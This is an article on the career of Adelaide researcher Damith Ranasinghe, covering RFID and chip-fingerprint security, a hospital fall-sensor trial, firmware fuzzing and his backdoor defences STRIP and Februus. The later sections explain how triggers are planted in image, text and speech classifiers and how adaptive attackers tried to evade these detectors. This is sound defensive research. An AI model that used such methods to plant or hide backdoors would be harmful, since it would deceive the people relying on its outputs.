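# Damith C. Ranasinghe: Career and Research in Hardware and Deep Learning Security

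## Career, posts and collaborators

Damith Chinthana Ranasinghe is an engineer and computer scientist, and an associate professor at Adelaide University in South Australia. He has worked on three problems: identifying cheap objects by radio, sensing the movements of people and animals, and protecting computer systems from attack. Since 2019 his security research has also covered neural networks, the trained models behind most current AI. In his Adelaide University staff profile, *Damith Ranasinghe*, he calls himself "an Engineer at heart" and gives his fields as autonomous systems, AI, and the security of AI and of embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices.

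### Basic terms

Radio-frequency identification (RFID) lets a reader identify an object at a distance through a tag, which is a microchip with an antenna. Many tags have no battery, so the reader's radio field powers the chip, which sends back its identifying number. In his doctoral thesis, *New directions in advanced RFID systems*, Ranasinghe (2007) points out that dirt, grease or a bad angle can make an optical bar code unreadable, and that anyone with a printer can copy one. But an RFID chip that must cost very little and run on the reader's power cannot carry out strong conventional encryption, so the tag can be cloned and its owner tracked.

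A neural network classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a traffic-sign classifier takes the pixels of a photograph, computes a score for each type of sign it covers, and outputs the type with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's many internal parameters until its outputs match the labels on a collection of example images.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. A chosen signal, called the trigger, later activates it. For example, an attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a particular sticker to the training data and label them as speed-limit signs. The finished model still classifies ordinary signs correctly, so a routine accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor, but the model misclassifies any stop sign that has the sticker. Ranasinghe also calls backdoors Trojans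 in his papers.

An adversarial example requires no tampering with training. The attacker takes a finished model and alters an input until the model errs, perhaps by changing many pixels slightly or by covering a small area with a printed patch. In a photograph, such a patch may look just like a backdoor trigger, but it exploits a weakness left by normal training rather than one an attacker planted.

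### Adelaide, the Auto-ID Labs and the doctorate

Ranasinghe received a bachelor's degree in information technology and telecommunication engineering, with first-class honours, from the University of Adelaide in 2002, according to his biography in the bookseller Abbey's listing of *Unique Radio Innovation for the 21st Century*. He edited this 2010 book on RFID networks with Michael Sheng and Sherali Zeadally. After graduating, he worked in the Auto-ID Labs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Cambridge and Adelaide, according to the same biography.

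These laboratories grew out of the Auto-ID Center, founded in 1999. The Cambridge Auto-ID Lab describes the centre as a partnership between almost 100 companies and seven research universities, with Adelaide as the Australian member. Its main product was the Electronic Product Code, a numbering system for RFID tags that its backers intended as a replacement for the retail bar code. According to the MIT Auto-ID Laboratory's *About RFID Lab*, the centre was replaced in October 2003 by the Auto-ID Labs, which continued the research, and EPCglobal, which took charge of the network that would use the codes.

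Peter Cole (1936–2020) brought Adelaide into the Auto-ID Center, which he joined in 2002, and then directed its laboratory there. He was an electronic engineer with more than 30 patents and had chaired a South Australian RFID company from 1984 to 1999. By June 2003, a year after finishing his first degree, Ranasinghe had a joint paper with Cole at the centre's annual meeting. In his thesis acknowledgments, Ranasinghe thanks Cole for the chance to work with him and the freedom to move between fields. He also thanks Braden Phillips and Daniel Engels, one of the founders of the MIT centre, for guiding him towards privacy and security.

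The University of Adelaide's library record confirms Ranasinghe's PhD from its School of Electrical and Electronic Engineering, dated 2007. Much of the thesis is radio engineering. Ranasinghe develops theory for the coupling between reader and tag, and designs antennas for readers, very small labels, and tags on metal objects, which are awkward to tag. A later part tests circuits that switch on battery-powered labels remotely, so that the labels do not drain their batteries while waiting.

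The security research starts in the middle of the thesis. Ranasinghe lists threats to low-cost tags, including eavesdropping, cloning and surveillance of the people carrying them, and proposes ways for tags and readers to authenticate each other and keep messages confidential. These methods need unpredictable numbers, so he also analyses a hardware random number generator, which he worked on with Srinivas Devadas and Daihyun Lim. Among the building blocks he considers is the physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences give each chip its own responses, which can be used like a fingerprint. PUFs became one of his main subjects in the following decade.

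Cole and Ranasinghe edited a book on the same questions, *Networked RFID Systems and Lightweight Cryptography: Raising Barriers to Product Counterfeiting*, published in November 2007. Lightweight cryptography is encryption simple enough to run on a tag. RFID Journal's *Authentication and Security* presents this as the aim of the Adelaide laboratory, because existing techniques required too much computation and a usable one had to let tags and readers authenticate each other without making the tag complex or expensive.

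### Posts since 2007

After his doctorate, Ranasinghe was a research associate at the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing in 2007 and 2008. The dates come from *Damith Ranasinghe*, a page by CROSSING, a laboratory of the French research agency CNRS. His publications from those years, written with Duncan McFarlane, Alexandra Brintrup and others, cover RFID in manufacturing and objects that carry their own data through a supply chain.

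Ranasinghe had returned to Adelaide by 2010, since the 2010 biography describes him as leading research at the Adelaide laboratory. CROSSING gives the later date of 2012 for his return, as a lecturer in the School of Computer Science and director of the Auto-ID Lab. He may also have become a lecturer before 2012, because an old University of Adelaide staff page, *Dr Damith Ranasinghe*, gives him that title and lists no paper later than 2011.

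Sources also differ on his title at the laboratory. The 2010 biography and the old staff page list him as "associate director", while CROSSING lists him as "director" from 2012. A promotion around 2012 would explain the difference, but none of the three sources mentions one.

The sources agree that he became a senior lecturer in 2015. Adelaide University dates his promotion to associate professor to 2018, while CROSSING dates it to 2019. Both lists still mark the senior lectureship as current, so neither is fully reliable, but 2018 is more likely because the university is the better authority on its own appointments.

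The laboratory's standing in the international network has also changed. The *Auto-ID Labs Research Projects Summary Report* (May 2019), from GS1, the standards body behind the bar code, named the participating universities and did not include Adelaide. The name stayed in use locally. An earlier version of Adelaide University's *Damith Ranasinghe* profile says he leads a research group "at the Adelaide Auto-ID Lab", and the present version still links to the laboratory's website. By then most of the group's work had little to do with product codes.

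Ranasinghe's employer changed when the University of Adelaide and the University of South Australia merged to form Adelaide University. The Premier of South Australia's *Adelaide University achieves formal registration* set out the plan, and the new university announced its opening on 5 January 2026 in *A bold new future for Australian higher education begins today* (2026). Papers from before the merger carry the University of Adelaide's name. He now belongs to the School of Computer Science and Information Technology, within the College of Engineering and Information Technology, according to Adelaide University's *APrf Damith Ranasinghe*, a directory entry that he updated in April 2026. At the University of Adelaide, he belonged to the School of Computer Science and later, it appears, the School of Computer and Mathematical Sciences.

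### Students and co-authors

Almost all of Ranasinghe's papers on neural networks have a current or former doctoral student as first author, so his supervision record is a fair guide to how the work developed. Adelaide University lists him only as co-supervisor for students who began before 2016, and mostly as principal supervisor for those who began in 2016 or later.

Yansong Gao worked with Ranasinghe on both hardware and AI security. Ranasinghe co-supervised Gao's doctorate, from 2014 to 2017, on PUFs made from silicon and from nanoscale components. In 2019 Gao was first author of two papers that Ranasinghe and Surya Nepal co-authored. One was on generating keys from PUFs in small devices, and the other presented STRIP, a method for detecting backdoor attacks on neural networks. The move into AI security thus began among people who already worked together on chips. According to the profile,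 STRIP is Ranasinghe's most cited paper, with 796 citations in the Scopus database, about three times as many as Februus, the next on his list.

Bao Gia Doan was a doctoral student from 2018 to 2022, with Ranasinghe as his principal supervisor. He developed Februus, a defence that cleans suspect images, and later worked on adversarial patches called TnT and on Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over their parameters instead of one fixed set. He has continued to publish with Ranasinghe since his doctorate, including a 2025 conference paper on backdoors in object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a scene.

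Quoc Viet Vo, also with Ranasinghe as principal supervisor, worked from 2019 to 2023 on attacks in which the attacker cannot see inside the model and can only submit inputs and observe the answers. Vo's thesis concentrated on attacks that need few queries, because a real service may detect or charge for each one. A 2026 paper, again with Vo as first author, is about certified defences, which come with a proof that changes to an input smaller than a stated size cannot alter the prediction.

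Ranasinghe has repeatedly written with two senior co-authors, Ehsan Abbasnejad and Nepal, of Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Abbasnejad first appears as a co-author in 2018, on a paper about recognising human activity from wearable sensors. He later co-wrote Februus, TnT, Doan's first Bayesian defence and all four of Vo's attack papers on the profile. Besides the PUF work and STRIP, Nepal has written with Ranasinghe on tools for finding faults in firmware, the built-in software of small devices.

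Other students worked on the remaining lines of research. From 2012 to 2018, Roberto Shinmoto Torres worked on battery-free wearable tags to prevent falls in hospital. Yang Su worked from 2017 to 2023 on security functions built from the memory of low-power devices. Hoa Van Nguyen and Fei Chen worked with conservation biologists on drones that find radio-tagged animals. That project began with a prototype called TrackerBots, followed by ConservationBots and GyroCopter, a spinning craft whose design was partly inspired by the flying saucer.

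More recent projects involve large language models. A doctoral student who started in 2025 is studying how robots can use these models to plan actions, and a 2026 conference paper that Ranasinghe co-wrote examines failures of spatial reasoning in teams of language-model agents.

### Funding and partners

The grants on the profile funded applications more than theory, and they show the same shift away from supply chains. From 2010 to 2014, the Australian Research Council (ARC) gave $355,000 (all sums are in Australian dollars) for research on managing uncertainty in RFID tracking networks, with Sheng, Cole and Ranasinghe as investigators. Another ARC grant, of $313,000 for 2014 to 2016, funded the PUF research, which Ranasinghe led. The National Health and Medical Research Council gave a larger grant of $1.6 million for a hospital trial of sensors to prevent falls, which he ran with the geriatrician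 Renuka Visvanathan and others.

His largest listed grant was $14.6 million from the South Australian government for mineral processing, but he shared it with more than 20 other investigators, so it is a poor guide to his own budget. The grants he led were all below $320,000. They include $272,000 from the ARC for tracking endangered species from the air and, for 2023 and 2024, $225,000 from the state's Defence Innovation Partnership for environmental monitoring with autonomous systems. No grant on the list has neural network security in its title, so the list does not show who funded that research.

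Ranasinghe's group worked with the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, to build an emulator called Icicle. It lets an ordinary computer run firmware written for many kinds of chips, such as those in medical devices, drones or satellites. Researchers can then test the firmware without the device by fuzzing, or feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. According to Adelaide University, the group has used Icicle and related tools to find bugs, reporting some to vendors and fixing others in open-source software.

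Ranasinghe describes the AI work in the same practical terms. He writes in the profile that the group has "helped uncover, study and highlight" vulnerabilities and proposed ways to mitigate them. He offers no opinion there on wider AI risk or regulation.

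## Radio tags, chip fingerprints and wearable sensors

### Counterfeits and cheap tags

A radio tag on a medicine packet gives little protection against counterfeiters who can copy the tag. The cheapest tags transmit a fixed number, which anyone with a reader can record and write to a blank tag for a fake packet. With ordinary cryptography, the tag would use a stored secret key to compute a response to a new challenge at each reading, so a recorded response would be useless the next time. But the cheapest tags have too few logic gates for most standard ciphers, and a thief who opens the chip may be able to read the key from its memory.

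In his papers from 2004 to 2008, Ranasinghe addressed both difficulties, usually with Cole as co-author. The earliest of these in his old publication list is a 2004 conference paper on security and privacy in low-cost RFID, written with Engels and Cole. In 2006 he, Lim, Devadas and Cole proposed a low-cost way to authenticate battery-free tags. A chapter on cloning followed in *Networked RFID Systems and Lightweight Cryptography*, the 2007 book he edited with Cole. He wrote or co-wrote six of its chapters, including one on how to evaluate such schemes.

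Another approach was to design a cipher small enough for the tag. In 2011 Ranasinghe, Mathieu David and Torben Larsen presented A2U2, which was designed for tags made with printed electronics and needed fewer than 300 gates. Within months Qi Chai, Xinxin Fan and Guang Gong published an attack that recovered the cipher's full secret key after querying the tag twice.

### How a chip's fingerprint works

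A PUF can identify a chip without a stored key. In a common type, the arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through a row of stages that are designed to be identical. The input, called the challenge, is a string of bits, each of which sets one stage to pass the signals straight through or swap them. A circuit at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. That depends on the chip's manufacturing differences, which even the manufacturer cannot reproduce on purpose.

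Before the chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer enrols it by sending it many random challenges and storing the responses in a database. To check a tag later, a verifier sends it unused challenges from the database. The tag runs them through its PUF and returns the responses. The verifier accepts the tag if fewer than a set number of bits differ from the stored responses, then deletes the used pairs so that an eavesdropper cannot replay them.

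The limit has to be above zero because heat, supply voltage and electrical noise can change the result of a close race. Suppose, as an invented example, that a response has 128 bits, and that the genuine chip gets 5% of them wrong on a second reading while a different chip differs from the database on about 50%. The genuine chip will then have about 6 wrong bits and the other chip about 64. If the verifier accepts up to 25 differences and the errors are independent, it will reject the genuine chip about once in a billion attempts and accept the wrong chip about once in a trillion. Real chips have less margin because their bits are partly correlated and the noise rises in hot or cold conditions.

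### Modelling attacks

An attacker doesn't need to copy the chip if software can predict its responses. In an arbiter PUF, the gap between the two arrival times is a sum of small contributions from the stages. For 64 stages, the response is 1 when

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₆₅φ₆₅ > 0

and 0 otherwise. The φ values are +1 or −1 and follow directly from the challenge, while the 65 weights w describe the individual chip. An eavesdropper who records enough challenges and responses can estimate the weights with standard machine learning. Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues showed in 2010 that a few thousand pairs are enough to predict a simulated 64-stage PUF with 99% accuracy. The invented verifier above would accept that model every time, since it would get only one or two of the 128 bits wrong.

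Gao and Ranasinghe tried to keep attackers from getting clean training data. Ranasinghe's profile lists a 2015 paper on obfuscating challenges and the 2018 design PUF-FSM. In OB-PUF, a 2016 version of challenge obfuscation, the tag receives only part of each challenge and fills in the rest with a randomly chosen pattern, so an eavesdropper never learns the full challenge. The server can still check the response because it built its own model of the chip at enrolment and can try each permitted pattern in turn. PUF-FSM instead hides the response by placing a finite-state machine between the PUF and the outside world. This small circuit moves between fixed states according to the response bits.

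In *Machine-Learning Attacks on PolyPUFs, OB-PUFs, RPUFs, LHS-PUFs, and PUF–FSMs* (2019), Jeroen Delvaux developed efficient impersonation attacks on five such protocols, including both of these. He traced all five failures to hiding logic that was too lightweight to stop machine learning. Laboratory measurements can establish how noisy a PUF is and how much two chips' responses differ at the temperatures and voltages tested, but they cannot rule out that someone will find a better way to model it.

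The later PUF papers on the profile focus more on keys and software updates than on identifying goods. SecuCode (2021) uses a PUF already present in a battery-free device to protect new program code sent to the device by radio, and Wisecr (2023) sends code securely to many such devices at once.

### Movements from a tag without a battery

Machine learning, which threatened Ranasinghe's hardware through modelling attacks, was a tool in his work on hospital falls. In *Effectiveness of a Batteryless and Wireless Wearable Sensor System*, Shinmoto Torres, Visvanathan and colleagues (2016) cite figures showing that 84% of hospital falls happen in patients' rooms, mostly around the bed and chair. About 30% of falls among patients with dementia or delirium cause some injury. An alarm that sounds as a patient starts to get up could give a nurse time to help.

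The group's sensor is an RFID tag with an accelerometer, which measures movement and tilt. The tag has no battery, so it is light and needs no charging, but it can report only when it picks up enough power from a reader. The data therefore arrive at irregular intervals, with gaps when the patient's body blocks the signal. A classifier has to turn this stream into labels such as lying, sitting or walking, and then detect the change that means the patient is leaving the bed.

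Patients spend most of the time lying or sitting, so a classifier can score well overall and still miss the exits. One of the group's 2016 papers addressed this imbalance with conditional random fields, statistical models that label a whole sequence and take neighbouring labels into account. By 2018 the group was using neural networks that label every sensor reading rather than blocks of fixed length. It tested the wearable system first on healthy older people and then, in a pilot published in 2017, on older hospital patients. Such tests can measure how many exits a system detects and how many false alarms it raises, but whether patients fall less also depends on how quickly staff respond.

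### The AmbIGeM trial

Visvanathan, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2022) tested that in a clinical trial of the Ambient Intelligent Geriatric Management (AmbIGeM) system on three wards in Adelaide and Perth. Two were geriatric evaluation and management (GEM) units, which assess and treat older patients after a short acute stay so that they can return home. The third was a general medicine ward.

Patients in the trial wore a Bluetooth device instead of the battery-free tag. The device sat in a singlet pocket over the breastbone and contained an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. When the software detected a risky movement, it sent an alert to phones the staff carried. Staff could choose which movements counted as risky for each patient.

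The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts with usual care and the wards switch to the new system one after another. All three wards gave usual care for 25 weeks. The Adelaide GEM unit then switched, followed by the Perth GEM unit 25 weeks later and the Perth general ward 25 weeks after that. Every ward gets the system and serves as its own comparison. But because each ward uses the system only after its period of usual care, other changes over time can be mistaken for an effect of the system. With only three wards, local events such as a change of staff are also less likely to average out.

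The trial recruited 3,239 patients aged 65 or over and found no statistically significant difference in the rate of falls, the rate of falls causing injury or the share of patients who fell. Pham, Visvanathan, Strong and colleagues (2022) report in *Cost-Effectiveness and Value of Information Analysis of an Ambient Intelligent Geriatric Management System* that the trial had enough patients to detect the effect it was planned around, and that patients found the system acceptable and had no privacy concerns.

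The favourable result came from a post hoc analysis, which the researchers had not planned before the trial. On the two GEM units, the rate of falls with the system was 0.64 times the rate under usual care (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 1.68). For falls causing injury, the ratio was 0.34 (0.11 to 1.15). Pham and colleagues describe both reductions as statistically significant, but both intervals include 1, meaning no difference, so neither is significant by the usual test. The interval for injurious falls is compatible with either a large reduction or a small increase.

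Ranasinghe writes in his profile that the trial was the world's first of a wearable sensor for preventing falls, and that it demonstrated that "harm from falls can be mitigated" in GEM units. He doesn't mention that the main result was negative. The trial is good evidence against using this system for older hospital patients in general. For GEM units, it gives a reason to run another trial but doesn't demonstrate that the system reduces harm from falls.

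Pham and colleagues asked whether another trial would be worth the money. Using data from 1,660 GEM patients, they estimated that the system reduced the number of patients with an injurious fall by 36 per 1,000 and saved A$4,554 per patient. Its cost-effectiveness remained uncertain whatever value they put on preventing such a fall. The best size for a new trial was 4,376 patients, with an expected benefit only 1.1 times its cost. They concluded that hospitals should adopt the system in GEM units, but also called for a comparison with other ways to prevent falls.

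That conclusion is about how to decide under uncertainty, and does not make the effect itself more certain. It also depends on assumptions, such as a value of $7,000 for each patient spared an injurious fall. Evidence on other hospital sensors is also limited. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of clinical trials* (2021) found only three randomised trials of sensors for preventing falls in hospital.

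### Finding faults in firmware

A fault in a device's firmware can be dangerous or give an attacker a way in. Ranasinghe's group builds fuzzers to find such faults. Each fuzzer starts with a simple input, changes it at random, runs the program and records which parts of the code the input reached. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Over millions of runs, the fuzzer reaches deeper into the program, and a person investigates any crashes.

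Random changes rarely get past an exact comparison. If the code continues only when four bytes match a fixed value, a random guess succeeds about once in four billion tries. Fuzzers therefore add instrumentation, extra code that can reveal when one byte matches, so they can solve the comparison a byte at a time. Before *Icicle* (Chesser, Nepal and Ranasinghe, 2023), developers often had to write this instrumentation separately for each type of processor. *Icicle* first translates the firmware into a common intermediate language, which let the researchers write each technique once and use it on five processor families.

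An existing fuzzer for ARM chips, run with Icicle instead of its original emulator, found all 16 bugs it had found before and a new one in firmware that looks up the name of a month without checking that the date is valid. Another crash in soldering iron firmware was a false alarm because it needed a temperature that the software does not allow. Chesser and colleagues explain this in the text but still count two new bugs in their summary. On MSP430 chips, which earlier emulation-based fuzzers did not support, they found seven new bugs. Five were in Goodwatch, a replacement firmware for Casio calculator watches, and two were in a USB example from Texas Instruments. They found none in a commercial heart-rate tracker, although the fuzzer reached almost all of its code.

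Chesser, Nepal and Ranasinghe (2024), in *MultiFuzz*, gave each peripheral register its own stream of input data. Firmware reads from many peripherals, such as buttons, sensors and serial ports, but earlier fuzzers supplied all the data from a single file. If one changed byte sent the program down a different path, every later byte could go to the wrong peripheral, so a letter meant for the serial port could become a button reading. With separate streams, a change to one leaves the others intact. In tests on 23 real firmware programs, MultiFuzz reached significantly more code than two earlier fuzzers on 14 of them and found 18 new bugs. Scharnowski, Woerner and colleagues (2023) had independently developed the same idea in *Hoedur* and reported 23 new bugs.

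These totals don't show which tool is better, because the researchers tested different sets of programs. Some of the crashes may also be impossible on the real device. Chesser and colleagues identified seven false alarms of their own and reclassified nine bugs from earlier papers as false. To compare fuzzers, researchers have to run them on the same programs with known bugs.

Ranasinghe's group built such a test, *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026). They wrote a precise condition for each known bug, then replayed the inputs saved by nine fuzzers to see which bugs those inputs triggered. They also showed why the amount of code reached can mislead. In one thermostat program, more than 35% of the code that a fuzzer reached was accessible only because it had exploited a bug. Hoedur came first with 150 bugs and MultiFuzz second with 144, both totals including some labelled false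 alarms. Hoedur also found its bugs more consistently from run to run. The ranking is more credible because MultiFuzz is the group's own tool and Hoedur is a competitor's.

The group's newest fuzzer, presented in *DyMA-Fuzz* (Farrelly, Camtepe, Chesser and colleagues, 2026), handles direct memory access, in which a peripheral writes data to memory without going through the processor. Most earlier fuzzers could not supply data this way. DyMA-Fuzz finds where the data should go by monitoring the firmware for pointers to memory. It detected direct memory access in all 32 test programs that used it, compared with 26 for an earlier tool, and raised no false alarms on 48 that did not. It also reproduced eight known vulnerabilities, three of them in only some of the ten runs. It found no new bugs in the 14 larger programs used to measure code coverage, 13 of which other researchers had already fuzzed.

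A fuzzing run that finds nothing is weak evidence that firmware is safe. Duong and colleagues left obstacles that researchers usually remove beforehand, such as long delays and complicated peripherals, in one of their test sets. In 24-hour runs, the fuzzers together triggered 43% of the bugs in that set, compared with 73% in the easier one. They all failed to trigger one particular bug in Betaflight, a flight controller for drones. Finding it took manual analysis, changes to the program and far more than 24 hours of fuzzing.

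## Experiments on detecting and removing backdoors

Triggering a backdoor makes a model output the wrong class but causes no crash, so a tester has less evidence to work with than for a firmware bug. Ranasinghe co-developed two defences, STRIP and Februus, for people who cannot be sure that a model trained by someone else is safe. These users have some clean images but have never seen the trigger, which could have any shape, size or colour, so both defences check each input while the model is in use.

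### How STRIP works

A typical trigger works on any image, which makes it useful to an attacker. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect triggers. Laying a second image over a clean one should make the result hard to classify, but if the first image contains a trigger, the trigger should still determine the prediction.

Gao and colleagues' first example is a model that reads handwritten digits and classifies any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. They blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predictions varied. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, the model output 7 every time.

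STRIP blends each incoming image with N clean images chosen at random, and the model classifies every blend. For each blend, the model outputs a probability yᵢ for each class i. STRIP computes the Shannon entropy of these probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and averages it over the N blends:

H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ, where Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

The entropy of one blend is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one class, 1 if it splits it evenly between two, and about 3.32 if it splits it evenly among ten. STRIP flags the image if the blends' average entropy, H, is at or below a threshold.

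This formula measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction for each blend, not whether all the blends get the same class. A clean image would also score low if the model confidently assigned its blends to different classes. That may explain why STRIP performed worst on handwritten digits, where clean images had an average entropy of only about 0.19, compared with about 1 for small colour photographs.

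The defender can set the threshold without any triggered images. Gao and colleagues assume that the entropies of clean images follow a normal distribution and choose an acceptable false rejection rate. In one test on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30. Because 1% of values in a normal distribution lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, a false rejection rate of 1% gives a threshold of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27. The paper gives 0.28, and rounding can account for the difference.

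### What the STRIP tests found

Gao and colleagues planted backdoors in models for CIFAR10, MNIST's handwritten digits and GTSRB's German traffic signs. Each backdoor had an attack success rate of at least 99.86%. For each, they ran STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs, with 100 blends per input.

On CIFAR10 and GTSRB, STRIP caught every triggered input, even at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. It had no misses in 2,000 attempts, so the actual false acceptance rate for those backdoors is probably below about 0.15%. STRIP also caught every MNIST digit with a large heart-shaped trigger at a false rejection rate of 1%.

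The small square on MNIST was harder to detect. Gao and colleagues write that a false rejection rate of 1% "always" keeps false acceptance below 1%, but their table gives 1.85% for the square. To get it below 1%, they had to accept a false rejection rate of 3%. In the abstract, they claim only that false acceptance is below 1% overall, which fits the average of 0.46% they report later.

On traffic signs, where ten blends were enough, STRIP's check added 6.125 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.63 milliseconds, more than doubling the total time. A system could shorten this by classifying the blends in parallel.

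In further tests on CIFAR10, STRIP missed 0.1% of inputs carrying a 90% transparent trigger, at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. It missed none when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, whereas two earlier defences, Neural Cleanse and SentiNet, have trouble with large triggers. Gao and colleagues also planted ten triggers in one model, each with a different target class, and the worst false acceptance rate was again 0.1%.

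They then tried to defeat STRIP themselves by training a model to give clean and triggered inputs similar entropy. The attack success rate stayed at 99.95%, and the usual threshold no longer separated the two groups. But the clean inputs now had entropies above 3.0, close to the maximum for ten classes, and no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who checked the entropies of clean inputs before using the model would have reason to reject it. The test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker also kept those entropies normal.

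### Februus: cleaning the image instead

STRIP flags inputs that may contain a trigger but does not specify how to handle them. A self-driving car, for example, cannot ignore a stop sign just because it has a suspicious sticker on it. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore tried to remove the trigger and let the model classify what remained.

Februus finds the suspect area with GradCAM, an existing tool for explaining the predictions of image classifiers. A late layer of the classifier represents the image as a stack of coarse grids, each recording where certain visual features appear. GradCAM estimates how strongly each grid aᵢ affects the score of the predicted class, which gives a weight αᵢ. It then combines the grids into a heatmap:

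heatmap = ReLU(Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap keeps only the areas that support the prediction. In a triggered image, the strongest area should be the trigger. Februus covers the strongest area with a neutral colour. The defender decides in advance how much to remove by finding the largest area that Februus can cut out and restore without lowering accuracy on clean images too much.

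Removing part of the image without filling the gap could lower accuracy by as much as 10%, so a generative network fills it with what the missing part probably looked like. Doan and colleagues trained this network on clean images with randomly placed gaps. During training, two other networks assessed whether the results looked real, one using the whole image and the other using the filled patch. The training images are easy to collect because they need no labels.

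The experiments covered CIFAR10, German and Belgian traffic signs (GTSRB and BTSR), and photographs of 170 people from the VGGFace2 collection. The triggers included a flower, a Post-it note and a facial tattoo. Februus almost eliminated the attacks:

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on clean inputs before | Accuracy on clean inputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
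| CIFAR10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| BTSR | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| VGGFace2 | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

Accuracy on clean traffic signs fell by 1.65 percentage points on GTSRB and 1.44 on BTSR, although according to the abstract there is "no loss of performance" on either clean or triggered inputs. The claim is nearly true for faces. The GTSRB drop amounts to about 200 more errors on the 12,630 test images. Since most signs on real roads have no trigger, the lower accuracy would affect users all the time.

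Februus did better on triggered GTSRB signs than on clean ones, with 96.64% accuracy after cleaning. This is probably because it removes the sticker from a triggered sign but part of the sign itself from a clean one.

Doan and colleagues added the triggers to the images digitally, so the tests don't show how well Februus works against a real sticker photographed from different angles and in different light. Ranasinghe's group later studied physical triggers in its work on object detectors.

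Large triggers are also difficult to handle, because the generative network has to fill in more of the image. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, Februus kept attack success down to 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.61%. Speed was less of a problem. Februus added 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, depending on the task, and Doan and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for self-driving systems.

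They also tested attackers who know how Februus works. When the trigger was split into several pieces, the attack succeeded only 0.32% of the time. Training a model to hide its trigger from the heatmap worked, but it reduced both attack success and ordinary accuracy. It also lowered the model's average confidence to below 20%, which a defender could notice. Noise across the whole image could also mislead GradCAM, but the amount needed stopped the trigger from working.

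### Partial backdoors

A partial backdoor works only on inputs from certain classes. For example, a pair of glasses might let some employees pass as the director but have no effect when anyone else wears them. This is a problem for STRIP, which blends an input with images from other classes and relies on the trigger still working.

Gao and colleagues built a partial backdoor on CIFAR10, with a trigger meant to work only on images from seven source classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of triggered and clean images still differed somewhat. A defender with examples of triggered images might have used that difference, but STRIP assumes that the defender has none. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against partial backdoors.

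Februus looks for the trigger without relying on blending, so the original face or object stays in the image. Doan and colleagues planted a partial backdoor that worked on 50 of the 170 people in their face data. Februus cut the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, while accuracy on clean faces fell from 90.72% to 89.6%.

According to Doan and colleagues, this was the first measured defence against a partial backdoor, but the result is much weaker than their others. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 15.24% chance each time would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Removing more of the image would lower the attack's success rate but would also reduce accuracy. The results can't be compared directly with those of Gao and colleagues, who used different data and gave no false acceptance rate for their partial backdoor.

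### Text, speech and graphs

STRIP needs only a way to perturb the input and a model that outputs probabilities, so it could also work on inputs other than images. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended it to text and speech. Doan and Ranasinghe were among the co-authors, and a journal published the paper in 2021.

For speech, the method adds another recording to the incoming one. For text, it replaces a random 70% of the words with distinctive words from another text. In a test with only two classes, positive and negative film reviews, taking the new words from a review of the opposite class reduced false acceptance from 10.3% to 2.05% at a false rejection rate of 3%.

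The results varied with the task and the type of network. An LSTM processes words in order, while a convolutional network detects local patterns. The figures for speech exclude recordings in which the trigger did not activate the backdoor.

| Task and network | False acceptance at 3% false rejection | False acceptance at 1% false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Consumer complaints, LSTM | 3.50% | 19.6% |
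| Consumer complaints, convolutional | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits, 1D convolutional | 3.55% | 5.35% |
| Spoken digits, 2D convolutional | 5.45% | 7.75% |

The abstract is more favourable than these results. At 3% false rejection, it gives average false acceptance rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for speech. The text figure matches the average of the best two models, but the average of all three is 1.9%. The speech figure is for one of the two networks, and the average of both is 4.5%. At 1% false rejection, the method misses almost one in five triggered complaints on the LSTM.

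The abstract also states that STRIP can always reach 0% on both error rates for images, but the paper reports an exception. On a backdoored image model that other researchers had published, STRIP had a false acceptance rate of 7.3% at 3% false rejection. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor's lower attack success rate of 97.44%. This is plausible, but a defender cannot choose how reliable the attacker's trigger is. This model is also the only one in the paper whose backdoor came from someone else.

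In text, STRIP was also worse at detecting triggers shorter than the seven or ten words used in the main tests. It replaces 70% of the words in each altered copy, so a one-word trigger disappears from about 70% of the copies, which then behave like clean text. But the one-word trigger was a weaker attack, with a success rate of about 70%.

These text models had between 2.8 and 4.1 million parameters and sorted text into two or ten classes. The results don't carry over directly to large language models, which write open-ended answers. A defender would first have to choose a measure to replace entropy over a fixed set of classes.

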